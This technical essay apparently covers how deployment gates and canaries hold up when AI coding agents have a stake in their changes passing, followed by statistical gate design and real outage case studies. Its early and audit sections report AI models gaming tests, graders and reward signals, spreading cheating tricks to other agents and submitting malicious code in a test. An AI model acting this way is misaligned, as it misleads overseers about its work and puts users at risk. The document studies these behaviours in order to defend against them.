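A test result doesn't record how the agent obtained it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) rewarded a coding model for passing tests and built a monitor that examines the record of each attempt and flags illegitimate methods, such as finding somebody else's fix instead of working one out. The team then compared a model trained on test results alone with one that also lost reward for flagged attempts, averaging the figures over three benchmarks.

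| Outcome | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by a legitimate route | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed by a flagged route | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who compared only the totals would have chosen the model that cheated more. During training without the monitor, legitimate performance could get worse while the pass rate stayed high, so the decline was not visible in the test results.

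The drop from 28.6% to 0.6% probably overstates the improvement. The team used the monitor both to train the model and to measure the result, and a model trained this way may learn routes that the monitor doesn't recognise. The team searched for new routes throughout training and added those it found, which reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

Models still look for shortcuts after the shortcuts have been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) cleared the answers out of the environment before giving models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects. Nearly every model still searched for an answer at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that leaked their answers. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training.

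*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) also found that models cheat more on harder tasks, using games and puzzles with planted shortcuts. When a model played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, it almost always cheated again after cheating once. If production work follows the same pattern, the risk of cheating is highest for changes that a gate has already rejected several times, because those are likely to be the hard ones.

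*Multi-step SWE* designs its grading programs on the assumption that any submission may attack them. Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of these programs, and several attacks succeeded. In one, a function that stored its answers to repeated inputs appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, while a legitimate reference solution was 38 times as fast. These attacks show that the grading had weaknesses, but not how often agents would exploit them. Storing answers can be a genuine optimisation, as in the online shop's price cache, or a trick, depending on whether inputs repeat as often in real use as they do in the test.

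### Training and contact with other agents

A model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because the grader (the program that scores its work in training) rewards it. These motives lead to the same behaviour until the two sides want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run:

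1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second set with the two preferences swapped.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

If neither side's preferences affected the model, the copies would behave alike. The more often the first copy breaks the promise compared with the second, the more the model's behaviour favours the grader.

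| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The tendency to side with the grader also rose across 14 coding evaluations in which the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Additional training that taught another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

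This is good evidence that training on graded tasks can increase a model's attention to the grader. It doesn't establish how released models behave, because these versions of o3 had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models with a test program they knew was easy to fool, until the models learned to pass without solving the task. They then showed code from these models to other models as examples. They counted a submission as cheating only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test program and failed a stricter one.

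With ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. These differences suggest that copying depends heavily on the model and is not an inevitable result of greater skill. Cheating also spread through shared memory and written plans. On hard tasks, it sometimes continued through a chain of agents after the agent that first cheated had left. Code review reduced cheating, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some honest solutions.

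The test program was unusually weak, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary development. However, the behaviour spread by a common route. Once a trick gets past a gate, it stays in the shared code, where later agents may read it as accepted practice.

Agents can also optimise against human approval. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for hacking skills submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test allowed open internet access and had some safeguards switched off, so it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

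### From test suites to live canaries

The experiments above concern test suites, benchmark scores and graders. No published study appears to examine whether coding agents game the metrics of a live canary.

The closest evidence comes from Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two times the model learned to game this process. At first, the training system discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures didn't count. A canary judge that excludes metrics with no data from its score has the same weakness. Later, the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less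 and changed the reward.

Live signals from real users can therefore be gamed. However, Cursor's process changes the model itself after collecting a huge number of responses, whereas an agent usually gets one verdict at a time from a canary.

An earlier study in the appendix to *SpecBench* measured speed, as canaries also do. Agents tried to speed up individual pieces of GPU code. In 74% of cases, the piece ran faster on its own but the training program that used it did not. This figure probably overstates gaming, because measurement noise can hide the effect of a real improvement. For example, doubling the speed of a piece that takes 1% of the total running time saves only 0.5%.

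There are several reasons to doubt that gaming of tests will carry over to canaries:

- A canary uses new requests from real customers. A table of stored answers would fail on the first order that wasn't in it.
- An agent in a sandbox can run its tests many times an hour, but a canary may take hours or days to return a verdict. The agent has far fewer chances to learn what passes.
- Developers commonly train coding models on test results. A model with no training on canary verdicts has had less opportunity to learn how to influence them.
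- Cheating in one setting is a poor predictor of cheating in another. In the games that Roth and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs.

Jackson and colleagues add that real users make cheating harder to hide, because they complain when the model fails them. This applies only to harm that users notice and trace to the product, and a customer who pays a slightly outdated price may never notice it.

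However, an agent can change the code that produces a canary's metrics, as in the earlier example of the deleted line that recorded payment errors. Choosing changes by their results on live traffic can also favour those that exploit the metrics, even if the agent didn't intend to. A model that attends closely to whatever scores its work may treat a canary as another grader. Højmark and colleagues include monitors of deployed models in their definition of a grader, although they didn't test any.

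The arguments against carry-over are convincing for tricks that depend on knowing the test inputs. They are much weaker for harm that the chosen metrics don't measure, because an agent can cause it without knowing the inputs or making many attempts. For example, a gate that measures only failed orders would promote a change that removes the shop's price check on the first try.

A controlled experiment could measure the effect directly. Two groups of identical agents would work on the same tasks in a simulated service, and each agent would revise its change several times. One group would see the canary's verdicts, while the other would only be asked to improve the code. If the first group's final changes scored better than the second group's on the canary's metrics but worse on measures the canary leaves out, weak engineering couldn't explain the difference, because both groups would be equally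 skilled.

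## Designing gates for an author with a stake in passing

Until someone runs such an experiment, operators have to design gates without knowing how hard agents will try to get past them. A cautious operator can assume that the agent wants its change promoted whether or not the change is sound, then check which parts of the gate's guarantee still hold. The agent need not be malicious, because keeping whatever passes can have the same effect as deliberately gaming the gate.

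### What the guarantee takes for granted

In the Microsoft example, a build that crashes 10% more often has only a 2.5% chance of passing the non-inferiority gate. That figure depends on four assumptions about the data.

The sample has to be fresh, meaning that it had no influence on the change. An author who tunes a change to recorded requests breaks this assumption. An author who can withdraw a canary when the early results look poor and start another also breaks it, because the gate is then applied only to the luckier samples.

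A gate's metrics have to cover the harm a build could do, because a build that causes only unmeasured harm passes as often as a harmless one, which is 80% of the time in the same example.

The canary has to run under conditions similar to those the change will face after full release. A three-hour canary on a weekday at 1% of the load supports conclusions only about weekday hours at that load. If an author keeps revising a change until it passes, its remaining faults will tend to be ones that appear later or only at full load, because the gate rejects versions with faults that show up during the canary.

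Finally, the measurements have to be independent of the change. Much of a service's telemetry (the measurements a running program sends to its operator) comes from the code under test. If a new version reports only a quarter of its failed orders, a true failure rate of 0.2% appears as 0.05%, half the baseline's 0.1%. More traffic makes this worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong rate. A new version can also change which customers are counted, for example by driving away those with slow connections before they reach the checkout.

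To prevent these failures, the operator has to engineer the system so that the test's assumptions hold, since a stricter significance level doesn't fix any of them. The author's incentives determine how much pressure those assumptions come under.

### When it pays to submit a worthless change

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a regulator who must approve or reject a product whose maker knows more about it than the regulator does. In economists' terms, the regulator is the principal, who sets the rules, and the maker is the agent, who is tested. In a promotion gate, the operator is the principal and the author is the agent.

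In their example, a drug company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing and an effective one has an 80% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to earn $5 million from the trial and lose $5 million overall, so it doesn't run the trial, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to earn $50 million, for an average profit of $40 million after paying for the trial.

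With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, each group of 21 then produces on average one useless approved drug (20 × 5%) and 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs are useless. The test's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the reward has changed. Cutting the chance of a false approval to 0.5% would make testing useless drugs unprofitable again.

In general, a worthless submission pays if

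chance of passing × reward > cost of trying.

Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of approval, so submitting it pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance is 4.94% and the break-even point falls to about $1 billion. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation, which add to the real cost of submitting a useless drug.

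### Rewards that deter

A regulator can also let the reward depend on how strong the evidence is. Let *C* be the cost of trying and *f*(*Z*) the most the author may earn when the trial produces evidence *Z*. Authors of worthless products gain nothing on average if the expected value of *f*(*Z*) is at most *C* whenever the product is worthless. Dividing by *C* gives

E[*f*(*Z*)/*C*] ≤ 1.

This matches the definition of an e-value in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025), a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. An e-value is the single-look counterpart of an e-process. The rewards that deter worthless submissions are therefore exactly the e-values multiplied by the cost of trying. If the e-value is 25.6, as it was after the gambler's eight straight wins, a company that paid $10 million may earn at most $256 million.

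Bates and colleagues also prove that a regulator who has no idea how many submissions are worthless should use only rewards that make worthless submissions unprofitable for their authors. Those authors then stay away, and the regulator at worst breaks even. Under other rewards, the regulator takes a net loss if almost all submissions are worthless.

Among all the reward schemes that deter unsound submissions, an author with a sound product does best under an ordinary pass-or-fail test at a significance level of *C*/*R*, where *R* is the most the product could earn. A pass-or-fail gate is therefore fine, but its threshold should depend on what the author stands to gain and lose rather than default to the customary 5%.

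Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also let the author choose the sample size, and consider both kinds of error. They find a critical p-value threshold at which an author whose product only matches the existing standard breaks even. Below it, the regulator makes no false approvals, because nobody with a worse product applies. Lowering the threshold further can only block more good products or discourage their authors from applying, so the best threshold is never below the critical one.

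In their model, an author with a substandard product always chooses the smallest sample allowed, because collecting more data costs money and makes a lucky result less likely. A gate should therefore set a minimum sample. The robot-skill system described earlier is wrong to let the author set the canary's length in the update request.

For a cancer drug expected to earn $5 billion, Hossain and colleagues put the critical threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make the usual 0.05 needlessly strict. That range depends on counting the typical $650 million of fixed spending, which gives 650/5,000, or 0.13. But much of that money pays for development, and a company that discovers only afterwards that its drug is useless can't get it back. If only a $50 million trial remains to be paid for, the threshold is 0.01. Coding agents are in the same position, since they have already written the change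 when they decide whether to submit it.

### Authors who are unsure

Both models assume that authors know how good their product is. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, an author has only a belief about the product's quality, and the decision to submit reveals something about that belief.

Suppose a submission costs the author 5 points, promotion is worth 100, and a bad change passes 1% of the time. An author who submits must expect at least a 5% chance of promotion. A change that is certain to be bad offers only 1%, so the author must see at least a 4% chance that the change is sound. In the least favourable case, 1,000 such submissions include about 40 sound changes, all of which pass, and 960 bad ones, of which about 10 pass. At most 19% of promotions are then bad. For a threshold τ below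 *C*/*R*, the general bound is

share of bad promotions ≤ τ(*R* − *C*) / ((1 − τ)*C*).

A non-inferiority gate can't limit this share by itself, because it doesn't control what authors submit. Adding a cost to submit provides some control. The bound is also tighter if authors dislike risk, since they then need more confidence before they submit.

Pricing submissions requires agents to judge their own changes accurately, but Zeng and colleagues found in *Multi-step SWE* that coding agents are often overconfident. An agent that believes all its changes are sound will submit all of them at any price below the reward.

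### Authors who choose when to stop

An author who can also watch the results and choose when to stop will eventually get a worthless product past an ordinary significance test, so trying is profitable whenever the reward exceeds the cost. Bates and colleagues dealt with experiments that have a fixed number of rounds. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends their result to experiments of any length that the author may stop at any time. If the author is rewarded once, on stopping, a reward schedule deters worthless submissions exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

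Rewards paid along the way need more care, because evidence can fall again after the author has collected. Chugg and colleagues propose milestones. The operator pays *r*<sub>*j*</sub> the first time the evidence reaches level *a*<sub>*j*</sub>. By Ville's inequality, a worthless product ever reaches that level with a probability of at most 1/*a*<sub>*j*</sub>, so the payment costs at most *r*<sub>*j*</sub>/*a*<sub>*j*</sub> on average. The schedule deters if these costs add up to no more than the entry cost:

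Σ *r*<sub>*j*</sub>/*a*<sub>*j*</sub> ≤ *C*.

The operator can spend this allowance early or late. In one of the paper's examples, the milestones are at evidence levels 2, 4 and 8. If the operator spends 80% of the allowance on the first milestone and 10% on each of the others, the payments are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.8 times the entry cost. If the operator spends 80% on the last and 10% on each of the others, they are 0.2, 0.4 and 6.4 times the entry cost. An author who reaches every milestone earns a total of 2.8 times the entry cost under the first schedule and 7 times under the second, but the second schedule pays most of that at the last milestone.

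A rollout can work the same way, with traffic as the reward. Suppose the shop's agent values each percentage point of traffic at 1 point and loses 5 points for submitting a change. The evidence comes from the earlier bet that a change is sound, which tests the null hypothesis that the canary fails at least 1.5 times as often as the baseline. The last column gives the typical number of informative pairs a harmless change needs.

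| Share of traffic | Added value to the author | Evidence required | Allowance used | Informative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the canary) | 1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 1 | 110 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 2 | 150 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 190 |

Every submission gets a canary, whether or not the change is sound, so the canary's full value counts against the allowance. With the remaining 4 points, the shop could instead release the change to everyone in a single step once the evidence level reaches about 25, after roughly 160 pairs.

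The staged schedule requires more evidence in total, but a harmless change reaches everyone in over a quarter less time. This is because pairs arrive ten times as fast once the canary has 10% of the traffic, provided that the baseline grows with it. A change that fails at least 1.5 times as often as the baseline has at most a 2% chance of reaching everyone, compared with 4% for the single step, although it has up to an 11% chance of reaching a tenth of the traffic. The shop can also take traffic back if the evidence weakens, which makes bad submissions less attractive.

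Such schedules can also keep out sound changes. Chugg and colleagues show that an author who discounts late rewards steeply enough can't expect to recover the entry cost, even with a sound product.

### What an AI agent has to lose

These results require an author who pays something for trying and adjusts to the price. An AI agent may fail on both counts.

A submission costs an agent almost nothing. If it uses 50 cents of computing and the team running the agent values a release at $500, deterrence requires a threshold of 0.1%. That is less forbidding than it looks, since a non-inferiority gate at 0.1% needs about twice as much data as one at 2.5% for the same power. But the agent itself doesn't pay the 50 cents, so the operator has to create a cost that matters to it. There are several candidates:

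- **Quotas.** Suppose an agent may submit ten changes a week. If it has fifteen sound changes ready, a bad submission displaces a good one. If it has only three, seven submissions are free.
- **A shared risk budget.** Every failed attempt raises the evidence that later attempts at the task need. This deters only an agent that takes later attempts into account, and if several agents share the budget, one agent's careless submissions slow down the others.
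- **Lost autonomy.** After a rejection, the agent's next changes need human approval. This takes up reviewers' time, and a gate that rejects one harmless build in five will often penalise careful agents as well.

Deducting points for every attempt is a good way to discourage an author from resubmitting a bad change until it passes. If the change passes 2.5% of the time and promotion is worth 100 points, deducting 2.5 points per attempt reduces the expected gain to zero. An author who resubmits until the change passes needs 40 attempts on average and loses 100 points to earn 100. However, a bad change will still pass eventually if the author keeps submitting it.

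Whether agents respond to such charges is an open question. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that a legal penalty works on any competent goal-directed agent if it affects the agent's goals and the agent learns of it, even without training on that penalty.

Experimental results are more mixed. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest certified one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest overall. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Five of the twelve models complied every time even with the small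 fine.

Gemini responded to the size of the fine roughly as deterrence theory predicts, but the theory doesn't explain why the model complied when there was no fine. The small fine apparently made breaking the rule seem permissible for a low price. Telling an agent that each failed submission uses up one unit of its quota may likewise make doubtful submissions seem acceptable. Because the twelve models differed so much, operators would have to measure how the agents they use respond.

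An agent can also pursue a goal that the penalty doesn't affect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, had instructions to create conflict. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept going, treating a report against it as more conflict. The paper points out that courts, contracts and liability can still act on the organisations that run agents. This suggests that a gate should penalise the team that deploys an agent as well as the agent.

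Deducting points for each submission may not deter an author who values the harm itself. Suppose promotion is worth 100 points to the author and the damage is worth a further *H*. If each submission deducts 5 points and a bad change passes 2.5% of the time, the author gains on average by submitting one whenever *H* exceeds 100. The operator controls the value of promotion but not *H*, so no fixed deduction is certain to be enough.

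If the four assumptions hold, the gate still caps the probability that a harmful change from this author passes, but it doesn't limit the size of the harm. A 2.5% chance of a $10 million loss costs an average of $250,000 per attempt. The change may also do harm without passing, because the canary runs it on real customers before any verdict. To limit the harm, the operator has to restrict what the running code can reach.

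### Keeping the gate out of the author's reach

Wu and colleagues put the parts of their gate that judge a change into a protected layer, which no submitted change can rewrite or bypass. This layer contains the scoring program, access to test data, the statistical test code and the record of the risk budget. Their error bound assumes that the layer works as declared. A proposal to alter the layer needs a separate justification, and approvals under the old rules don't cover the altered version.

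The verdict must also apply to the exact version the gate tested. In their image-classifier experiment, Wu and colleagues checked the accepted model's digital fingerprint before training continued from it. A rollout tool can do the same by installing only builds whose fingerprint the gate has approved. The count of attempts must persist across restarts, because an author who could reset it would restore the risk budget.

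Protecting the verifier slows down honest work because many ordinary changes touch logging code. For example, an agent that rewrites the shop's payment module has good reason to edit the line that records payment errors. The operator can split such work so that a person approves the new measurement before the agent submits the feature, but this adds a review to every change that affects a metric.

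The operator can avoid part of this drawback by measuring from outside the program. For example, the payment provider has its own count of failed orders, whatever the checkout reports. Outside counts show less detail and miss internal problems such as rising memory use. The gate can use both outside and internal measurements and hold the change if they disagree.

The author shouldn't control who receives the new version. A router outside the program can assign customers at random after the author has submitted the final build. Ideally, the program can't detect whether it is running as a canary, so it can't behave differently when it is. Engineers need to know which logs came from the canary when they investigate a fault, but the system that collects the logs can add that label afterwards.

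### Hidden metrics and limited feedback

An operator can hide some of the gate's metrics from the author, as SpecBench held back some of its tests. The shop might show its agent the failure rate and the checkout time but hide a comparison of the price each customer saw with the price they paid.

The agent's instructions should say that customers must pay the price they saw, because an agent that doesn't know this rule may break it by accident. Only the metric that checks compliance needs to stay hidden.

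Hidden metrics become less effective with use. The first time one blocks a change that looks good on every visible metric, an agent can infer that the gate measures something else and may work out what it is. The operator then has to replace or rotate metrics, which makes results harder to compare over time. Unexplained rejections also frustrate engineers, so Google added explanations to its verdicts.

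The gate still needs to limit its feedback when every canary uses new customers, because the metrics stay the same and the agent can learn which metrics count. If the gate reports that a version passed on latency but not on failed orders, the agent can target failed orders in the next version, either by fixing the fault or by gaming the metric. Reporting only pass or fail reveals much less, but it also makes real faults harder to fix, so the agent needs more attempts, and each one uses up traffic.

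One compromise is to give the agent detailed results from the sandbox and an early screening canary, but only a verdict from the final canary. A person can see the final canary's full results. If that person tells the agent exactly what to fix, however, the operator should count the conversation as feedback, because the agent then has the withheld information.

Testing each attempt on a fresh sample exposes more customers to versions that fail. If ten attempts in a row each go to a new 1% of customers and the gate rejects them all, 10% of customers will have used a rejected version. A small shop could also run out of customers who haven't yet been in a test.

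### Audits as a deterrent

Audits of promoted changes can catch harm that the gate's metrics missed, but they are a weak deterrent unless the penalties are large. Suppose a bad change passes 2.5% of the time, a promotion earns the author 100 points, and each submission deducts 1 point. The author then gains an average of 1.5 points from each bad submission. Only one bad submission in forty passes and can be audited, so the expected penalty per bad promotion must be at least 60 points to cancel that gain. If the operator audits 20% of promotions and always finds the fault, the penalty must be at least 300 points, three times what the promotion earns. Raising the deduction for each submission from 1 point to 2.5 would also cancel the gain.

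Audits can also shape an agent during training, when it doesn't need to know the penalty in advance. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models to earn high scores from a scoring model with known weaknesses. They audited some answers with a better scorer and fined those that the weaker one had overrated by more than a set tolerance. Their main comparison held the audit probability times the fine constant. Without audits, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers with a large fine barely changed that figure (67.2%), while auditing 20% with a fine one-tenth as large raised it to 71.4%. Wang and colleagues think rare, large fines work badly partly because a few extreme penalties dominate each training step.

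They also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those that the weak scorer rated higher than a second scorer did by more than a set threshold. Per audit, this was about as effective as choosing at random. But 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold (95% interval 0.1% to 7.5%), compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could still be chance, and the models had only one to two billion parameters. Even so, the result is a reason to choose at least some audits at random, so that an author can't avoid every audit by staying just below a threshold.

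## Failures that appear only after promotion

An audit can find only harm that has already left evidence. A latent failure is a deployed defect that does no visible harm until something triggers it, such as time, load or an unusual input. KL and colleagues describe some regressions at Meta as "slow burns visible only after hours of cumulative traffic". A gate with the right metrics and accurate data can still promote such a change, because the defect does no visible harm during the canary.

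### How much a short canary can reveal

Suppose a fault crashes a machine once per 10,000 machine-hours. A canary of 50 machines running for two hours gives 100 machine-hours, so the expected number of crashes is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−0.01</sup>, or about 1%. After promotion, a fleet of 10,000 machines has about one such crash every hour.

If a change causes an average of one crash per 10,000 machine-hours, the rule of three says the operator needs 30,000 machine-hours for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. A canary of 50 machines would take 25 days to run that long, while the full fleet of 10,000 would take three hours. If the canary runs for two hours without a crash, the operator can rule out only rates above about 3 crashes per 100 machine-hours, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the fleet would have 300 crashes an hour.

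These figures assume that the hazard is constant. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the rate at which machines that have run for *t* hours without failing now fail. The chance that a machine lasts *t* hours is

*S*(*t*) = exp( −∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *h*(*u*) d*u* ).

Running 50 machines for two hours is as informative as running 100 machines for one hour if *h* is constant, but not if *h* grows with age, as it does with a memory leak. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the square of the time since the program started, so its integral is proportional to the cube, and one machine in 10,000 fails within two hours. A two-hour canary of 50 machines then has a 0.5% chance of showing at least one failure. At 48 hours the integral is 24<sup>3</sup> = 13,824 times as large, and 75% of the machines have failed. Even a two-hour canary of 5,000 machines would have only a 39% chance of showing at least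 one failure.

No analysis of the first two hours can establish the hazard on the second day, so the operator has to assume something about how the hazard changes over time. Short canaries work well because many faults appear as soon as the new code runs, like the Netflix playback bug that a sequential test caught in 11 seconds, but the next one may take longer to appear. For outcomes that arrive late, Lindon and Kallus suggest that experimenters may need to keep monitoring until they have observed every unit for a window fixed in advance.

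### What triggers a latent failure

A longer canary helps with some triggers much more than with others.

| Trigger | Example | Does a longer canary help? |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A memory leak, or a cleanup task that runs minutes later | Yes, if it outlasts the delay |
| Load | A slower operation that keeps up until requests surge | Only if a surge comes during the canary |
| Rare input | A request that times out at exactly the wrong moment | Slowly, in proportion to traffic |
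| A later change | A new policy or setting that activates idle code | Only if someone makes that change during the canary |
| Interaction between versions | One version writes data that another can't handle | Only if both versions work on the same data |

Load can turn a small slowdown into an outage. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and a change raises the time per request from 10 to 15 milliseconds. The server's capacity falls from 100 requests a second to 67. At the usual load of 40 requests a second, both versions keep up, and the canary shows somewhat higher latency but no errors. At 80 requests a second, the old version still keeps up, but the new one falls another 13 requests behind every second.

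A similar failure affected Azure's networking gateways on 30 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). An earlier change had made a shared control service slower to process each configuration request. When a temporary restriction on operating-system updates expired, many gateways restarted within a short period, and their requests overwhelmed the service. Engineers needed nearly three and a half hours to trace the problem to the earlier change. Rolling that change back ended the outage.

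A day earlier, Microsoft had deployed an internal service in its Sweden Central region at peak hours, which emptied the service's caches. Two defects in how the service read those caches made the problem worse, and traffic to the system behind it rose to about 20 times normal. The online shop's price cache carries the same risk. After a few months, the main database may no longer have the capacity to answer every price lookup, and a restart at a busy hour would send every lookup to the database at once.

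*FIRE* (2026) describes a failure triggered by a rare input on a platform that replays production requests in experiments. A ranking service cancelled requests that took too long but let a background task for each request keep running. If a request timed out while its task was running, the task could crash by using memory that the program had already released. The replay sent enough such requests to crash the service repeatedly. Monitoring detected the crashes quickly, but they showed only which service had failed, not which experiment's requests had triggered the defect.

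Later changes are hard to gate because they often reach production by a different route than code does. In Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, as paddo recounts, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. This made a generated file larger than the code had room for, and the network's proxy program crashed. Feature flags can create the same problem by design, since they turn code on without a new deployment. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair running services, includes ten latent code defects that a flag switches on, such as a memory leak. A canary can't catch defects in code behind a flag that is off, because that code doesn't run. Turning the flag on is the real release, so it needs its own gate.

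### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door is Microsoft's network of servers at more than 210 sites, which carries traffic between the public and its customers' applications. Customers change their settings constantly and expect the changes to take effect worldwide within minutes. A "control plane" translates each change into metadata, and a "data plane" of servers at the edge sites applies it. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how a server handled each update:

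1. A master process loaded the new configuration.
2. Worker processes, which serve customers, began to use it for new requests.
3. The server reported success to the rollout system.
4. Some time later, the master process freed the memory that the configuration no longer needed.

The rollout system was a staged gate that advanced a configuration only while errors and latency stayed within strict limits. At each stage, it also rechecked the earlier ones. After a successful rollout, it saved the configuration as the last known good snapshot, which an automatic rollback restores.

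On 29 October, a particular sequence of legitimate customer changes, handled by two different versions of the control plane, produced metadata that was incompatible with the data plane. The metadata loaded normally, the workers served traffic, and every health check passed. But the code miscounted how many parts of the program were still using a piece of data, which made the master process crash about five minutes after the update. The gate waited only about one minute between stages, so it could advance the change before the crash occurred.

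Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's final review, which gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | A configuration change introduces the incompatible metadata |
| 15:36 | The pre-production stage applies it and stays healthy |
| 15:39 | Most edge sites have it |
| 15:41 | The crashes begin in pre-production, and customers start to lose service |
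| 15:43 | The gate detects the crashes and blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | The crashes have spread to every edge site |
| 17:40 | Engineers start to deploy a repaired configuration |
| 18:30 | Some customers see improvement |
| 00:05 | Service is back to normal |

If the pre-production stage had waited six minutes, the crash would have happened there and the gate would have stopped the rollout. More traffic or more metrics wouldn't have helped. Rechecking the earlier stages didn't help because most sites already had the configuration two minutes before the first crash.

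Judging the rollout successful too early also complicated the recovery, because the system had saved the faulty configuration as the last known good. Microsoft couldn't return to the latest snapshot, and it decided against older ones for the sake of stability. Engineers instead removed the faulty settings from the snapshot by hand.

When the master process crashed, it took down all the workers on its server, and restarting them meant reloading hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. In a follow-up post in the *Azure Front Door* series, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that each server kept a local cache that cuts a restart to about an hour. The first latent failure triggered a second one, because the recovery process, which runs only after a crash, had a defect that invalidated the cache.

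In its preliminary account, quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, Microsoft blamed a defect that let deployments bypass safety validation. The final review instead describes a configuration that passed the validation.

A bypass caused the outage of 9 October. Two days earlier, a customer's change had triggered a control-plane defect that created bad metadata, and the gate had blocked it. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck metadata by hand, which bypassed the gate, and the metadata crashed servers in Europe and Africa. According to a copy of Microsoft's timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the cleanup started at 07:30, customers were first affected at 07:50, and full availability returned at 12:50. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the error interrupted 26% of the service's data-plane resources in those regions.

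Microsoft then tightened its procedures so that no operation could skip the gate. This was the right fix for the 9 October failure, but it could not stop a configuration that the gate approved. Neither account lists a change written by an AI agent as a cause.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began with code that had been in production for two weeks. The code was part of Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a new kind of quota check on 29 May and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout. On 12 June a policy with blank fields was inserted, and Google's database copied it around the world within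 seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

In the GCP incident, the staged rollout spread the defect across regions before a policy triggered it everywhere at once. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) calls this "staging land mines across regions". The regional canaries received no traffic on the faulty path, so waiting two more weeks without such a policy would have added no evidence about it.

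Google had built in a switch that disabled the new check, and finished turning it on within 40 minutes. Most regions recovered within about two hours, but in the largest ones the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read from. Google (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted three hours.

The report's claim that a feature flag would have caught the problem in staging would hold only if someone had tried a policy with blank fields while the flag was on in a few places. With well-formed policies, the flag could have reached every region without a crash, just as the code did. Google's other promise, to also roll out policy data gradually, addresses the trigger more directly.

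### Claude Code, spring 2026

Latent failures don't have to cause crashes. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning removed when a user resumes a session after more than an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
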